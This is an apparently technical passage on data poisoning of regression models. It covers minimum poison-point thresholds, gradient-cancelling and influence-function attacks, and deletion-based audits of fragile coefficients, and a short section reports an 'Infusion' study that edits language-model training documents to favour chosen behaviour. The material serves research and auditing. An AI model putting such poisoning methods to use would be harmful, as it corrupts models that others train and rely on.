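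An unpenalised intercept raises the number of added points required for ridge regression to two. For logistic regression, Liu and Zhu's construction uses equal numbers of points in each class, and its total exceeds the proven minimum by at most one. They also show that one point is enough to teach only the decision boundary, where the score is zero, if the model has no intercept, and two are enough if it has one. This holds however strong the penalty is, because the teacher can choose a coefficient vector short enough to keep the penalty term small.

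In logistic regression, a stronger penalty requires more added points because the penalty's gradient at the target has magnitude λ‖β*‖, and each point can offset only a limited amount of it. With clean data present, the penalty adds λ‖β*‖² to β*ᵀG, which adds λ‖β*‖²/0.2785 to the number of points before rounding. In the example with 100 clean points, a penalty of λ = 10 raises the number from 22 to 31 for a target of 0.5, and from 886 to 1,784 for a target of 5. In ridge regression, one point with an unrestricted response is still enough, but it has to be more extreme.

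The limit also caps the coefficients that any training set can produce. At the fitted coefficients, every point, clean or added, contributes at most 0.2785 toward balancing λ‖β‖², so

‖β‖² ≤ 0.2785 (n + k)/λ.

Costa and colleagues need bounds on the coefficients for their global solver, and they use a different derivation to get a cap of the same form. When converted to a penalty of (λ/2)‖β‖², their simplest version has log 2 (about 0.693) in place of 0.2785, so it allows coefficient vectors about 58% longer.

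### A one-point claim for logistic regression

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) states that a single added point is enough for logistic regression as well as linear regression. The claim depends on a lemma that for any model and any vector, some data point has that vector as its gradient. The lemma is true for linear regression, where the construction above gives such a point.

The lemma fails for logistic regression even with one feature. For example, when β* = 1, no single point can produce a required gradient of −10. A point labelled +1 has the gradient −x/(1 + eˣ), and a point labelled −1 has the gradient x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both have a minimum of −0.2785, so the attacker needs 36 points. A single point can produce a gradient of +10 if it is labelled −1 and x is slightly above 10. With more features, the lemma fails for every required gradient whose dot product with β* is below −0.2785.

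The lemma would hold if the fitting software accepted any number as a label. The gradient for a label y coded as 0 or 1 is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of class 1. An unrestricted y would play the same role as the response in least squares. Labels between 0 and 1 don't help the attacker, because labels of 0 and 1 already give the largest contributions.

The original version of September 25, 2024 contains the claim, and Hoang had not posted a revision by March 2025. The mistake does not by itself invalidate the paper's main theorem, which concerns training with robust averages of gradients. For the geometric median, the proof needs only poison points whose gradient is zero, and a point whose features are all zero has a gradient of zero.

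### The threshold as a share of the data

Lu and colleagues express the limit as a ratio of poison points to clean points. They average the losses over the clean data, so their clean gradient is G/n, and their threshold for logistic regression is

τ = max{β*ᵀG / (0.2785 n), 0}.

If k/n is below τ, no choice of added points can produce the target. Above τ, suitable points exist if the features are unrestricted. In the example with 100 clean points, τ is 0.22 for a target of 0.5 and 8.86 for a target of 5. Computing τ takes one pass over the clean data and requires no training.

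The theorem covers any model whose loss depends on the features only through the score. The threshold depends on the range of values that the product of the score and the derivative of the loss with respect to the score can take. For squared loss with unrestricted responses, this product can take any value, so the threshold is zero. For logistic loss, the product has no upper bound but never goes below −0.2785, and this lower limit makes the threshold positive.

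*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that adds points one at a time and converges to the target, and proves a lower bound on the number of points needed. According to Lu and colleagues, that bound may be hard to compute even for logistic regression. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses Lu and colleagues' threshold to estimate, without running an attack, the smallest budget that would make a model misclassify a chosen input. The estimate is a lower bound only for the β* used to compute it, because reaching a different coefficient vector that misclassifies the same input may take fewer points.

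### The gradient-cancelling attack

To find the points, Lu and colleagues minimise the squared length of the gradient that remains at the target:

½‖G + Σⱼ ∇ℓ(β*; xⱼ, yⱼ)‖².

The attack starts from a random sample of clean examples and keeps their labels. At each step it computes the remaining gradient, slightly changes the features of every poison point to make that gradient smaller, and moves any point that has left the permitted range back inside. Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 passes of this procedure and then trained a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. The method refines an earlier attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, who also fixed a target and tried to satisfy its optimality condition.

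The search can stop before the remaining gradient reaches zero. In a model with a ridge penalty of strength λ, a remaining gradient of length δ leaves the fitted coefficients within δ/λ of the target. Without a penalty, no such bound holds in general, and a small gradient can leave a large error in directions where the data vary little.

On synthetic data for least squares, the attack reached the target at every ratio that Lu and colleagues tried, but when they used fewer poison points, those points lay further from the clean data. For logistic regression, they used 200 points based on the logical OR function and a range of target models that misclassify all of them. The attack cut accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the ratio reached τ.

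A sharper test used three clean points. Doubling the clean coefficients there requires a ratio of 0.67, and at 0.52 the attack stalled at every learning rate tried. Dividing the target by 1.1 lowered the required ratio to 0.51, and at 0.52 the remaining gradient then went to zero immediately.

In larger problems the attack needed somewhat more points than τ to converge. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the search becoming harder as the number of features grows.

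### Measurements on handwritten digits

The largest test of logistic regression used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with all ten digits as classes. The clean model classified 92.35% of the test images correctly. Lu and colleagues created a target model by altering the clean model's coefficients directly to raise its error, allowing a total change as large as the coefficient vector itself. The target model had an accuracy of 21.48% and a τ of 1.15.

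They compared gradient cancelling with two other attacks. TGDA, which the same researchers had published a year earlier, searches for damaging points without a target model. Gradient matching tries to align the gradient of the poisoned data with one that raises the error. The table gives the fall in test accuracy in percentage points. In the last column, the attacker had to keep the poison points within the range of the clean data.

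| Poison points per 100 clean | Gradient cancelling | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient cancelling, range limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 64 | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| 100 | 67 | 9 | 12 | 29 |

At a ratio of 1.15, accuracy fell by 70 percentage points, close to the target model's 71. Most of that damage occurred far below the threshold τ, since ten poison points per 100 clean ones lowered accuracy by 64 percentage points. A defender therefore cannot treat a ratio below τ as safe. The threshold applies only to reaching the target vector exactly, and other vectors near it, or between it and the clean model's vector, may be almost as harmful.

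The figure of 1.15 is also not a proven minimum for this problem. Lu and colleagues calculated it using the constant for two classes, 0.2785. The constant they prove for ten classes is about four times as large, which lowers the guaranteed threshold to roughly 0.29. They preferred the two-class figure because it predicted the attack's success better, but another of their experiments suggests that this figure can be too high. They targeted a model that TGDA had produced with a ratio of 1 and calculated a τ of 2.33 for it. If TGDA's model was fully trained, the true threshold can't have been above 1.

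Halving the target vector reduced τ from 1.15 to 0.54 and made the attack stronger. With three poison points per 100 clean points, the fall in accuracy rose from 23 to 44 percentage points. With 100 per 100, it rose from 67 to 80. The target itself lowers accuracy by only 71 percentage points, and halving it doesn't change its decisions, so the retrained model with the 80-point fall must have differed from the target. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether an attack has reached chosen coefficients. Lu and colleagues also tracked the remaining gradient, which is closer to what a parameter-targeting attacker needs to know, but they did not report the distance between the fitted and target coefficients.

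The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data and the model. Replacing images instead of adding them made little difference. Accuracy fell by 23.1 points when the attacker replaced a random 3% of the images, compared with 23.0 points when the attacker added 3%.

### Bounded responses and features

The one-point result for least squares depends on an unrestricted response. Suppose that responses must lie between −B and B. A point with score t = xᵀβ* and response y contributes t(y − t) toward β*ᵀG, and this is never more than y²/4. Least squares then has a limit of the same kind as logistic regression:

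**k ≥ 4β*ᵀG / B².**

In the one-feature model with a target of −1, β*ᵀG is 20. If responses can range from −6 to 6, each added point can offset at most 9 of this, so the attacker needs three. If they can range only from −1 to 1, each can offset at most 0.25 and the attacker needs 80, compared with ten clean records if the clean features are all ±1. The penalty now affects the count in ridge regression too, because it adds λ‖β*‖² to β*ᵀG. In an unpenalised model, one point with a long enough feature vector can still shrink all the coefficients by the same factor, because β*ᵀG is zero or negative for such targets.

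Bounds on the features matter only if they exclude the best points to add. With 100 clean points at x = 1 and a target coefficient of 0.5, the best points are at about x = 2.6. If features must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker has to use points near 1, and the number of added points required rises from 22 to 33. For a target of 5, the best points are within those bounds, so the number remains 886.

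With several features, bounding their values can raise the number of points needed far above what τ implies. Lu and colleagues remark that their characterisation holds for any range of features, but with bounded features a ratio above τ is necessary but not sufficient, because their construction places the poison points along G, where they may fall outside the permitted range. Suppose 100 clean records have features (0, 1), with 90 in class +1 and 10 in class −1, and another 10 have features (1, 0), half in each class. For the target (1, 0), G is (2.31, −40). The limit along β* requires only nine points. But if every feature must lie between −1 and 1, each point can offset at most 0.73 of the −40 in the second entry, so the attacker needs at least 55.

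More generally, for any direction v, dividing vᵀG by the most that one permitted point can contribute along v gives a lower bound on the number of added points. Only the direction of β* gives a useful bound when features are unrestricted, but if they are bounded, a defender can try several directions and keep the largest bound.

Costa and colleagues apply this idea to single coefficients, for features between 0 and 1. An added point in class +1 can only push a coefficient up, and a point in class −1 can only push it down. They derive bounds which imply that coefficient j always stays below

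(Σ xᵢⱼ over the clean records in class +1, plus the number of added points in class +1) / λ.

Each added point therefore raises this ceiling by at most 1/λ. The ceiling does not depend on how the attacker chooses the other features.

Koh and colleagues proved that if poisoning can produce a given model, it can often do so with copies of just two distinct points. Costa and colleagues caution that the theorem permits fractional copies, so it does not guarantee a solution with a fixed whole number of points in each class.

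On MNIST, keeping the poison images within the range of the clean data more than halved the fall in accuracy at every ratio of poison to clean points. With this limit, raising the number of poison points from 10 to 100 per 100 clean ones increased the fall by only two percentage points. But the limited images were harder to filter out. Lu and colleagues tested Sever, a defence that removes the training points with the most unusual gradients. With three poison points per 100 clean ones, Sever reduced the fall in accuracy from 23 to 13 percentage points for the unlimited attack, but only from 11 to 10 for the limited one.

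## Estimating a point's effect with influence functions

An attacker who compares thousands of candidate points needs a quick way to calculate how far each one would move the coefficients. The update formula gives the exact change for least squares and ridge regression, but in logistic regression, finding the exact change requires refitting the model for every candidate, which is slow. The influence function approximates the change using only the model fitted to the clean data.

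### From the optimality condition to an estimate

Suppose a new point (x, y) enters the fitting objective with a weight w, so that w = 0 leaves it out and w = 1 adds it in full. The fitted coefficients β(w) then satisfy

g(β(w)) + w ∇ℓ(β(w); x, y) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to w and set w to 0, where β(w) is the clean fit β₀. The first term becomes Hβ′(0). Here H is the Hessian of the clean fitting objective at β₀, the matrix of its second derivatives, penalty included. The second term becomes the point's gradient at β₀. Therefore

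**β′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(β₀; x, y).**

The influence function is the rate at which the coefficients start to move as the point's weight w increases from 0. To estimate the effect of the whole point, the attacker assumes that this rate stays constant up to w = 1, which gives β̂ − β₀ ≈ −H⁻¹∇ℓ(β₀; x, y). To estimate the effect of deleting a point, the attacker reverses the sign and computes H and β₀ on data that include the point.

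Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimators that tolerate some bad data. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, the rate at which the estimate changes as a tiny share of the data is moved onto one value. For the mean, this rate grows without limit as that value moves away from the rest of the data, while for the median it stays bounded. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method into wide use in machine learning and used it to trace predictions back to training examples. The paper averages the losses, so its Hessian is H/n and one added point has a weight of 1/n. The two factors of n cancel, so the estimated shift is the same as with summed losses.

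In least squares the point's gradient is −rx and H is XᵀX, so the estimate is Axr. This is the update formula without its denominator, the leverage factor 1 + h, so for one added point the estimate has the right direction but the wrong length. In the one-feature example, with A = 0.1, x₀ = 2 and r = −8, the estimated shift is 0.1 × 2 × (−8) = −1.6, which is 1 + h = 1.4 times the true shift of −1.143. The estimate is too large because it uses only the curvature of the clean data. It leaves out the added point's own curvature, and so doesn't account for the point's residual shrinking as the fit moves toward it.

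### The logistic form

For logistic regression it is simpler to code the classes as 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1. Let ŷ be the probability that the clean model gives to class 1. The point's gradient is then −(y − ŷ)x, and each clean record adds ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ to the Hessian. If W is the diagonal matrix with entries ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ), the estimate becomes

**β̂ − β₀ ≈ (y − ŷ)(XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹x.**

The factor y − ŷ makes the estimated effect larger for points whose labels have a low probability under the model. If the clean model gives class 1 a probability of 99% at some x, a point at x labelled 0 has an estimated effect 99 times as large as one labelled 1.

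The inverse matrix makes the estimated shift larger when the point's features lie along directions of low curvature. Koh and Liang describe this matrix as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. As in least squares, resistance is low along a direction if the clean features hardly vary along it. It is also low if the model is already almost certain about the records that do vary along it, because ŷ(1 − ŷ), which is at most ¼, is close to zero for those records. The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the estimated shift cannot be longer than ‖x‖/λ.

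These quantities are easy to obtain. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) designed measures of a record's effect on a logistic fit, which analysts could compute from the fitting software's output with little extra computation. SAS still offers them through a single option, documented in *The LOGISTIC Procedure*.

### Where the estimate fails

The errors are most obvious for high-leverage points. In the earlier example of 100 clean records at x = 1, half in each class, with no penalty, the clean coefficient is 0 and the curvature is 100 × ¼ = 25. The table shows the effect of adding one record labelled 1. The Newton step in the third column corrects the estimate by including the added point's curvature.

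| Feature value of the added point | Influence estimate | One Newton step | Refitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 12.1 | 0.242 | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 0.020 | 0.045 |

The estimate grows in proportion to x, but the true shift peaks near x = 12 and then falls because a distant point soon becomes easy to classify. At x = 100 the estimate is 44 times too large. It is also far higher than the estimate for the point at x = 12.1, even though that point moves the coefficient more than twice as far.

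Points in low-curvature directions have high leverage, so the estimate also exaggerates how much more they move the coefficients than other points do. In the earlier example with two strongly correlated features, a point at (1, −1) moves each coefficient seven times as far as a point at (1, 1) with the same residual, but the estimated ratio is 19.

The estimate for a group of points has a further error because it is the sum of the estimates for its members, while in fact each added point reduces the effect of the next. Ten copies of the point (2, −6) in the one-feature example have an estimated effect of −16. The true shift is −3.2, and no number of copies could lower the coefficient below −3, the slope of the line through the origin and the point. With several features, even the sign of the estimate can be wrong. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions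 for Measuring Group Effects*, constructed synthetic groups of records whose estimated effect on a prediction had the opposite sign to the effect given by a Newton step.

Even when leverage is low, the estimate fails on near-separable data, which a linear boundary can divide almost perfectly into the two classes. The fitted coefficients are large for such data, and *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) points out that the logistic curvature shrinks exponentially as they grow. Suppose 99 of the 100 records at x = 1 are in class 1. The clean coefficient is log 99, or 4.60, and the curvature is only 0.99. Adding one more record at x = 1 labelled 0 has an estimated effect of −1.00, but the true shift is −0.69. A Newton step gives −0.99, which is barely better, because the added point contributes almost no curvature at the clean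 fit. The error comes from the change in the other records' curvature as the coefficient moves. If the classes are perfectly separable and there is no penalty, no finite fit exists and the estimate is undefined.

A penalty reduces these problems only if it is strong enough. In the one-feature example, λ = 10 doubles the total curvature to 20 and halves h, so the estimate is 20% too large instead of 40%. The method also needs second derivatives, which not every loss has. Koh and Liang found that it greatly overestimated the effect of deleting training points from a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a kink. Replacing the kink with a smooth curve in the calculation raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects to 0.95.

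### How accurate it is on real data

The estimate works well for ordinary records in large datasets. Koh and Liang fitted logistic regression to 55,000 MNIST digits, then refitted it without each of the 500 images that had the largest estimated effect on one misclassified test image, removing one image at a time. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

Koh, Ang and colleagues tried to make the estimate fail. On each of five datasets, they deleted 1,700 groups of records, each making up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They chose most of the groups for the similarity or influence of their records. The estimates were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects on predictions and losses. They note that the estimates are instead too large for added points,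 as in the one-feature example.

Those correlations might reassure an attacker who only wants to rank candidates, but they don't hold everywhere. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that for a classifier of cat and dog pictures the estimate did not even rank groups correctly. On film reviews, the estimate was good when records greatly outnumbered features and got worse as they removed records. On pictures of dogs and fish, with 1,800 records and 2,048 features, it was accurate only under a strong penalty. All of these tests deleted existing records. Poison points are extreme by design, so an attacker should expect larger errors.

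The same leverage factor causes the opposite error when a defender estimates the effect of deleting a poisoned point: the estimate is too small. After the attacker has added (2, −6) to the one-feature data, the estimated effect of deleting it is +0.816, while the true effect is +1.143. The poisoned fit has already moved toward the point, which shrinks its residual. Rubinstein and Hopkins saw this when they added a mislabelled picture to a training set of trucks and cars. The influence estimate understated how much the picture had changed the model's score for that same picture.

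Influence scores can help find bad labels. Koh and Liang randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset. Checking emails in order of their estimated influence on their own loss repaired the data with less work than checking those with the highest loss first. But a defender has to trust whoever calculates the scores. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri showed that whoever trains a logistic regression can choose slightly different coefficients that push a selected record to the top of the influence ranking. They succeeded for up to 94% of the records they tried, with a drop in accuracy of about five percentage points.

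### Correcting the estimate

A Newton step uses the Hessian of the poisoned data in place of the clean one:

β̂ ≈ β₀ − (H + ∇²ℓ(β₀; x, y))⁻¹ ∇ℓ(β₀; x, y),

where ∇²ℓ is the added point's own contribution to the curvature. For squared loss this is exact, since the curvature does not depend on the coefficients. For a single point in logistic regression, it amounts to dividing the influence estimate by 1 + h, with

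h = ŷ(1 − ŷ) xᵀH⁻¹x.

Correcting the estimate for a single point requires no new matrix inversion, so an attacker who screens single points has little reason to use the uncorrected estimate. For groups, each new set of points requires a new inverse. *Rescaled Influence Functions* proposes a compromise that corrects each point for its own leverage and then adds up the results. In that paper's deletion tests, this came close to the full Newton step. But it can't account for points that overlap. For the ten copies of (2, −6), the corrected shifts add up to −11.4, still much larger in magnitude than the true shift of −3.2.

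Rubinstein and Hopkins proved bounds for logistic regression with normally distributed features. The bounds imply that, when one random record is deleted, the influence estimate's error is about √d times that of a Newton step, where d is the number of features. They ignore logarithmic factors and assume that the number of records, n, is much larger than d². They don't cover a point that an attacker has placed far outside the data.

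A Newton step can fail completely for such points when the clean model gives their labels a probability near zero, and the influence estimate ranks those points highly. In the earlier example with 75 of 100 records in class 1, adding a point at x = −83.3, also labelled 1, lowered the coefficient from 1.10 to −0.01. The influence estimate for that point is −83.3/18.75 = −4.44, which would take the coefficient to −3.34. The clean model gives the point's label a probability of almost zero, so ŷ(1 − ŷ) and h are almost zero too, and the Newton step gives the same −4.44. The point's actual pull weakens sharply as the coefficient nears zero. Accounting for this takes further steps, with a safeguard against overshooting, which amounts to refitting the model.

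### Turning the estimate into a search

The estimate is a smooth function of the added point's features, so an attacker can optimise it. If any large change will do, the attacker maximises the length of the influence vector, ‖(y − ŷ)H⁻¹x‖. An attacker with a target maximises the component toward β*, which is proportional to

(y − ŷ)vᵀx, with v = H⁻¹(β* − β₀).

The vector v is the same for every candidate, so after one calculation each new point costs only two dot products. The attacker can search with projected gradient ascent, which is the projected gradient descent described earlier with its steps reversed to raise the objective. With the label fixed, each step moves x slightly in the direction

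(y − ŷ)v − ŷ(1 − ŷ)(vᵀx)β₀,

which is the gradient of the component. The first term moves the features along the direction that best shifts the coefficients toward the target. The second changes the point's score under the clean model, making the chosen label less plausible whenever the point already pulls toward the target. Once the component stops growing, the attacker refits the model with the point included. If the only limit is on the length of x, the best point always lies in the plane spanned by v and β₀, because the component depends on x only through vᵀx and β₀ᵀx. The attacker then has just two numbers to search over, however many features there are.

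In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) used the length version to construct test points for privacy audits. They replaced a record near a corner of the data's range, started the new point at the mean of the opposite class, and kept it inside the smallest ball that contained the training data. The length objective suits auditing, which needs a shift that is easy to detect, whatever its direction. It is less useful for falsifying a particular coefficient.

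Neither objective is optimised at β*, so near the target the attacker should instead minimise the distance between the predicted coefficients and β*. A wide permitted range is a bigger problem, because the search then favours extreme points, where the estimate is least accurate. In the one-feature example, with responses no lower than −6 and x anywhere from 0 to 100, the estimate selects x = 100 instead of the best choice, x ≈ 5.2. If x could only go up to 2, the estimate would select the right point.

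Refitting the model after every step solves this problem. At the current poisoned fit, a small change δ in the point's features shifts the coefficients by approximately

−H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇ℓ] δ,

where H now includes the poison point and ∇ₓ∇ℓ is the matrix that describes how the point's gradient changes with its features. This is accurate for small enough steps even if the point itself has high leverage. In the one-feature example, the shift per unit of x is −0.39 at x = 2 and reaches zero at x ≈ 5.2, so the search stops in the right place. Koh and Liang note that for continuous features this is mathematically equivalent to the attacks that Mei and Zhu derived by differentiating the optimality condition.

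Koh and Liang tested the refitting version on the dog and fish pictures. They kept all but the last layer of an image network fixed, which makes training equivalent to logistic regression on the network's 2,048 output features. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. They tried to reverse each correct prediction by altering training pictures, with changes too small to survive rounding to the usual 8-bit pixel values. Altering one of the 1,800 training pictures was enough in 335 of the 591 cases (57%). Altering two was enough in 77% of cases, and altering ten was enough in all but one.

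The dataset made this attack unusually easy. It had more features than records, so the penalty is the only source of curvature in at least 248 directions, and the attack did push pictures along directions of low variance. Koh and Liang expect attacks to be harder with more training data. Measured in pixels, the changes were under 1% of the average distance from a picture to the centre of its class. They were about as large as that distance when both are measured in the network's features, which the regression used, so a defender who inspected those features might have noticed the changes. The attack targeted a chosen prediction, but because the score is a linear function of the coefficients, an attacker could use the same search to move the coefficients in a chosen direction.

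### Editing the training data of language models

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to neural networks, including small language models. They used approximate influence estimates to pick about 100 training documents, edited those documents to favour a chosen behaviour, and retrained the model briefly. On small image classifiers, the probability of the chosen wrong class rose in all 2,000 trials, but the model made that class its top prediction in only 37% of them, up from 10%. The edits sometimes affected a network of a different design, but only weakly. On language models, the edits usually made the chosen words somewhat more likely and very rarely changed which word the model ranked first. The method mostly strengthened tendencies that a model already had, and its effect on the image classifiers faded with longer retraining. Rosser and colleagues conclude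 that there is no good evidence that such edits would survive a full training run. They attribute the weaker results on language partly to errors in the influence estimates and partly to text, unlike pixels, not being changeable in arbitrarily small steps.

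## Changing a coefficient by deleting a few points

An attacker can also change a coefficient by removing records. Deletion leaves no fabricated record for a defender to find, but the attacker can only choose among existing records. Economists and statisticians study the same problem to learn whether a published result depends on a few observations, and most of the evidence on deletion comes from their work.

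### The search for the smallest set

In this section, k is the number of deleted rows and n is the number of rows in the full dataset. The deletion problem is to find the smallest k for which deleting some k rows and refitting reverses the sign of coefficient j. In another version, the goal is to change whether the coefficient is statistically significant. A coefficient is conventionally considered significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between random samples.

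Trying every set of rows is impractical even for small datasets. A dataset of 400 rows has more than a billion sets of four, and Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) calculate in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that checking them all would take over 33 years at one second per refit. For sets of 16 rows out of 16,500, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, put the figure at more than 10⁴⁶ years. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) prove in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, even the best exact method has a worst-case running time of at least the number of rows raised to a power that grows with the number of features.

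### Adding up influence scores

Broderick and colleagues replace the search with a sort. For a positive coefficient j in least squares, their method has four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data and give each row the score sᵢ = aᵀxᵢrᵢ, where a is column j of (XᵀX)⁻¹ and rᵢ is the row's residual. This is the influence estimate of how far deleting the row would lower the coefficient.
2. Sort the rows by score.
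3. Take rows from the top until their scores add up to more than the coefficient.
4. Delete those rows and refit.

If the refitted coefficient is negative, the result is fragile, even if the scores were rough. If it is still positive, deleting a different set of the same size might make it negative.

The method can make a positive coefficient insignificant by targeting the lower end of its confidence interval instead of the coefficient itself, or produce a significant negative result by targeting the upper end. In both cases, each row's score also includes its effect on the standard error. The method works for any estimator with a smooth optimality condition, including logistic regression. Scoring 16,500 households took a fraction of a second.

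Broderick and colleagues applied it to several well-known economics studies. One used a 2008 lottery in Oregon for places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Another measured how Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash transfers to poor households, affected consumption by those households and their better-off neighbours. Seven trials, each in a different country, tested whether access to small loans raised household business profits. The table shows some of the results, with standard errors in brackets.

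| Effect | Rows (approx.) | Original estimate | Rows deleted | Estimate after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans on profit, Mexico | 16,560 | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 | 0.40 (3.19) |
| Loans on profit, Mexico | 16,560 | −4.55 (5.88) | 15 | 7.03 (2.55), significant |
| Medicaid lottery on not being in poor health | 23,400 | 0.029 (0.005) | 156 | −0.001 (0.005) |
| Medicaid lottery on not being in poor health | 23,400 | 0.029 (0.005) | 224 | −0.009 (0.004), significant |
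| Medicaid lottery on days unimpaired by poor health | 21,900 | 0.381 (0.162) | 11 | 0.306 (0.161), not significant |
| Transfers on consumption, better-off neighbours | 4,300 | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 | 16.3 (8.9), not significant |
| Transfers on consumption, poor households | 10,500 | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 | −2.6 (3.5) |

In all seven loan trials, deleting less than 1% of the rows changed either the sign or the significance of the effect on profit. The effect of the transfers on poor households was much more robust, since reversing it required deleting 6.6% of the rows.

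The refits almost always confirmed the predicted change, but the method failed badly on one quantity in a more complex model of the loan trials. Broderick and colleagues tried to lower the estimated variation in effects between countries by deleting 0.5% of the data, but the refitted estimate rose sharply. The estimate was already close to its lower limit of zero, where a linear approximation is unreliable.

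### Why large samples can be fragile

Broderick and colleagues trace fragility mainly to a coefficient that is small relative to the noise in the data. They define the noise σ by σ² = n Σᵢ sᵢ², which makes the standard error approximately σ/√n. The largest change that the scores predict from deleting a given share of the rows is σT, where T depends on that share and on the shape of the distribution of scores. The method therefore predicts a change of sign when

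**|β̂ⱼ| / σ ≤ T.**

When 1% of the points are deleted, T is about 0.027 if the scores follow a normal distribution, and at most 0.0995 for any distribution. In a regression with one feature, σ is roughly the spread of the residuals divided by the spread of the feature. Household profits vary greatly for reasons unrelated to loans, so σ is large in the loan trials.

The standard error shrinks as the dataset grows, but σT does not. With normally distributed scores, deleting the worst 1% of rows moves a coefficient by about 0.027√n standard errors, which is four standard errors for 23,000 rows and 27 for a million. A highly significant coefficient can therefore still change sign. In a large enough dataset, deleting a fixed share of the rows, however small, can also turn an insignificant coefficient into a significant one.

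A coefficient can be fragile even when the data has no outliers and the model is correct. Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000 records from a correct linear model with normal noise, and found that deleting less than 1% of the records would change the sign of some of the resulting coefficients. Outliers raise σ, but for a given σ, a heavy-tailed distribution of scores has a smaller T. Removing outliers therefore doesn't guarantee a sturdy result. The original analysts of the Mexican transfers had excluded better-off households with consumption above 10,000, yet the results for the remaining better-off households were the fragile ones.

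### When points mask one another

The method can miss a damaging set when two or more points hide each other's effect, which statisticians call masking. Suppose a model with one feature and no intercept is fitted to 12 rows. Ten have x = 1, five with a response of 11 and five with −13, so these ten alone give a coefficient of −1. The other two rows are both at (10, 10). The coefficient for all 12 rows is 190/210, or 0.90.

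| Rows deleted | Coefficient predicted from scores | Refitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Two at (1, 11) | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| Both at (10, 10) | 0.814 | −1 |

An attacker who can delete two rows and chooses them by the scores will delete two at (1, 11), which leaves the coefficient's sign unchanged. Deleting both distant rows would reverse the sign. Each distant row has a small residual because the other keeps the fitted line close to it, so deleting either alone lowers the coefficient only to 0.82.

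The exact change from deleting a set D of rows shows where the error comes from:

β̂ − β̂₋D = (XᵀX − Σ_D xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_D rᵢxᵢ.

The summed scores use the same residuals as the exact formula but keep XᵀX at its value before the deletion. In the example, deleting the distant rows reduces XᵀX from 210 to 10, so the true change is 21 times the predicted change.

Huang and colleagues found such failures in realistic data. In one example, 1,000 simulated points followed a downward-sloping line, and ten distant points along a higher, parallel line made the overall slope positive. Deleting the ten changed the slope from 0.52 to −0.99, but using the summed scores to choose points selected a mixture of distant and ordinary ones, and deleting those left the slope positive. In gene-expression data from 65,539 mouse brain cells, deleting 172 cells was enough to reverse the association between two genes,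 but even deleting 656 cells chosen using the summed scores did not reverse it.

Adding up the exact effects of single deletions also failed in both cases. This method does correct for a single extreme outlier, whose influence score can be close to zero because the fit passes almost through it. Deleting the most influential row, refitting, and repeating worked in every test. In the 12-row example, this removes one distant row and then the other. On a simulated dataset of 75,000 rows and 50 features, the stepwise method took 75 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.03 seconds for summed scores.

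Huang and colleagues tested only deletions of up to 1%, and stepwise deletion can delete far more points than necessary when the smallest sufficient set is large. Moitra and Rohatgi regressed house values in 506 Boston census tracts on the share of land zoned for large lots and on the crime rate. Stepwise deletion removed 90% of the tracts before it eliminated the zoning effect, although removing 27% would have been enough. Those 27% were all the tracts with any such zoning, so deleting them leaves no data for estimating its effect.

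With one feature and no intercept, sorting the rows is enough to find the exact answer. The coefficient is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ² over the remaining rows, and its sign depends only on the numerator, so the best rows to delete are those with the largest xᵢyᵢ. In the example, this product is 100 for the distant rows and 11 for the rows at (1, 11). *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) extends the idea to any case where the effect of a deletion is a ratio of two sums over rows. Its algorithm is guaranteed to find the worst set of a given size by solving a short series of sorting problems, each in time proportional to n. If the model has other features, the guarantee applies to data from which the analyst has already regressed them out, and it treats that adjustment as fixed when rows are deleted. In the paper's applications, the worst set of one size often did not contain the worst set of a smaller size.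 Stepwise deletion cannot find both sets in such cases, because it never puts a row back.

### Proving that no small set exists

Finding k points whose deletion reverses a coefficient shows that k deletions are enough, but not that fewer would fail. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found published papers that overlooked this difference. A study of incarceration in the American South, with 504 rows, reported that reversing its result would require deleting at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by deleting 28 rows, or less than 6%. For a study of whether dictatorships overstate their economic growth, they needed to delete about 3% of the data, compared with the 5% the study reported. Their version of the influence method also found much smaller sets than the papers had reported, and they suspect numerical errors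 in the earlier software explain much of the gap.

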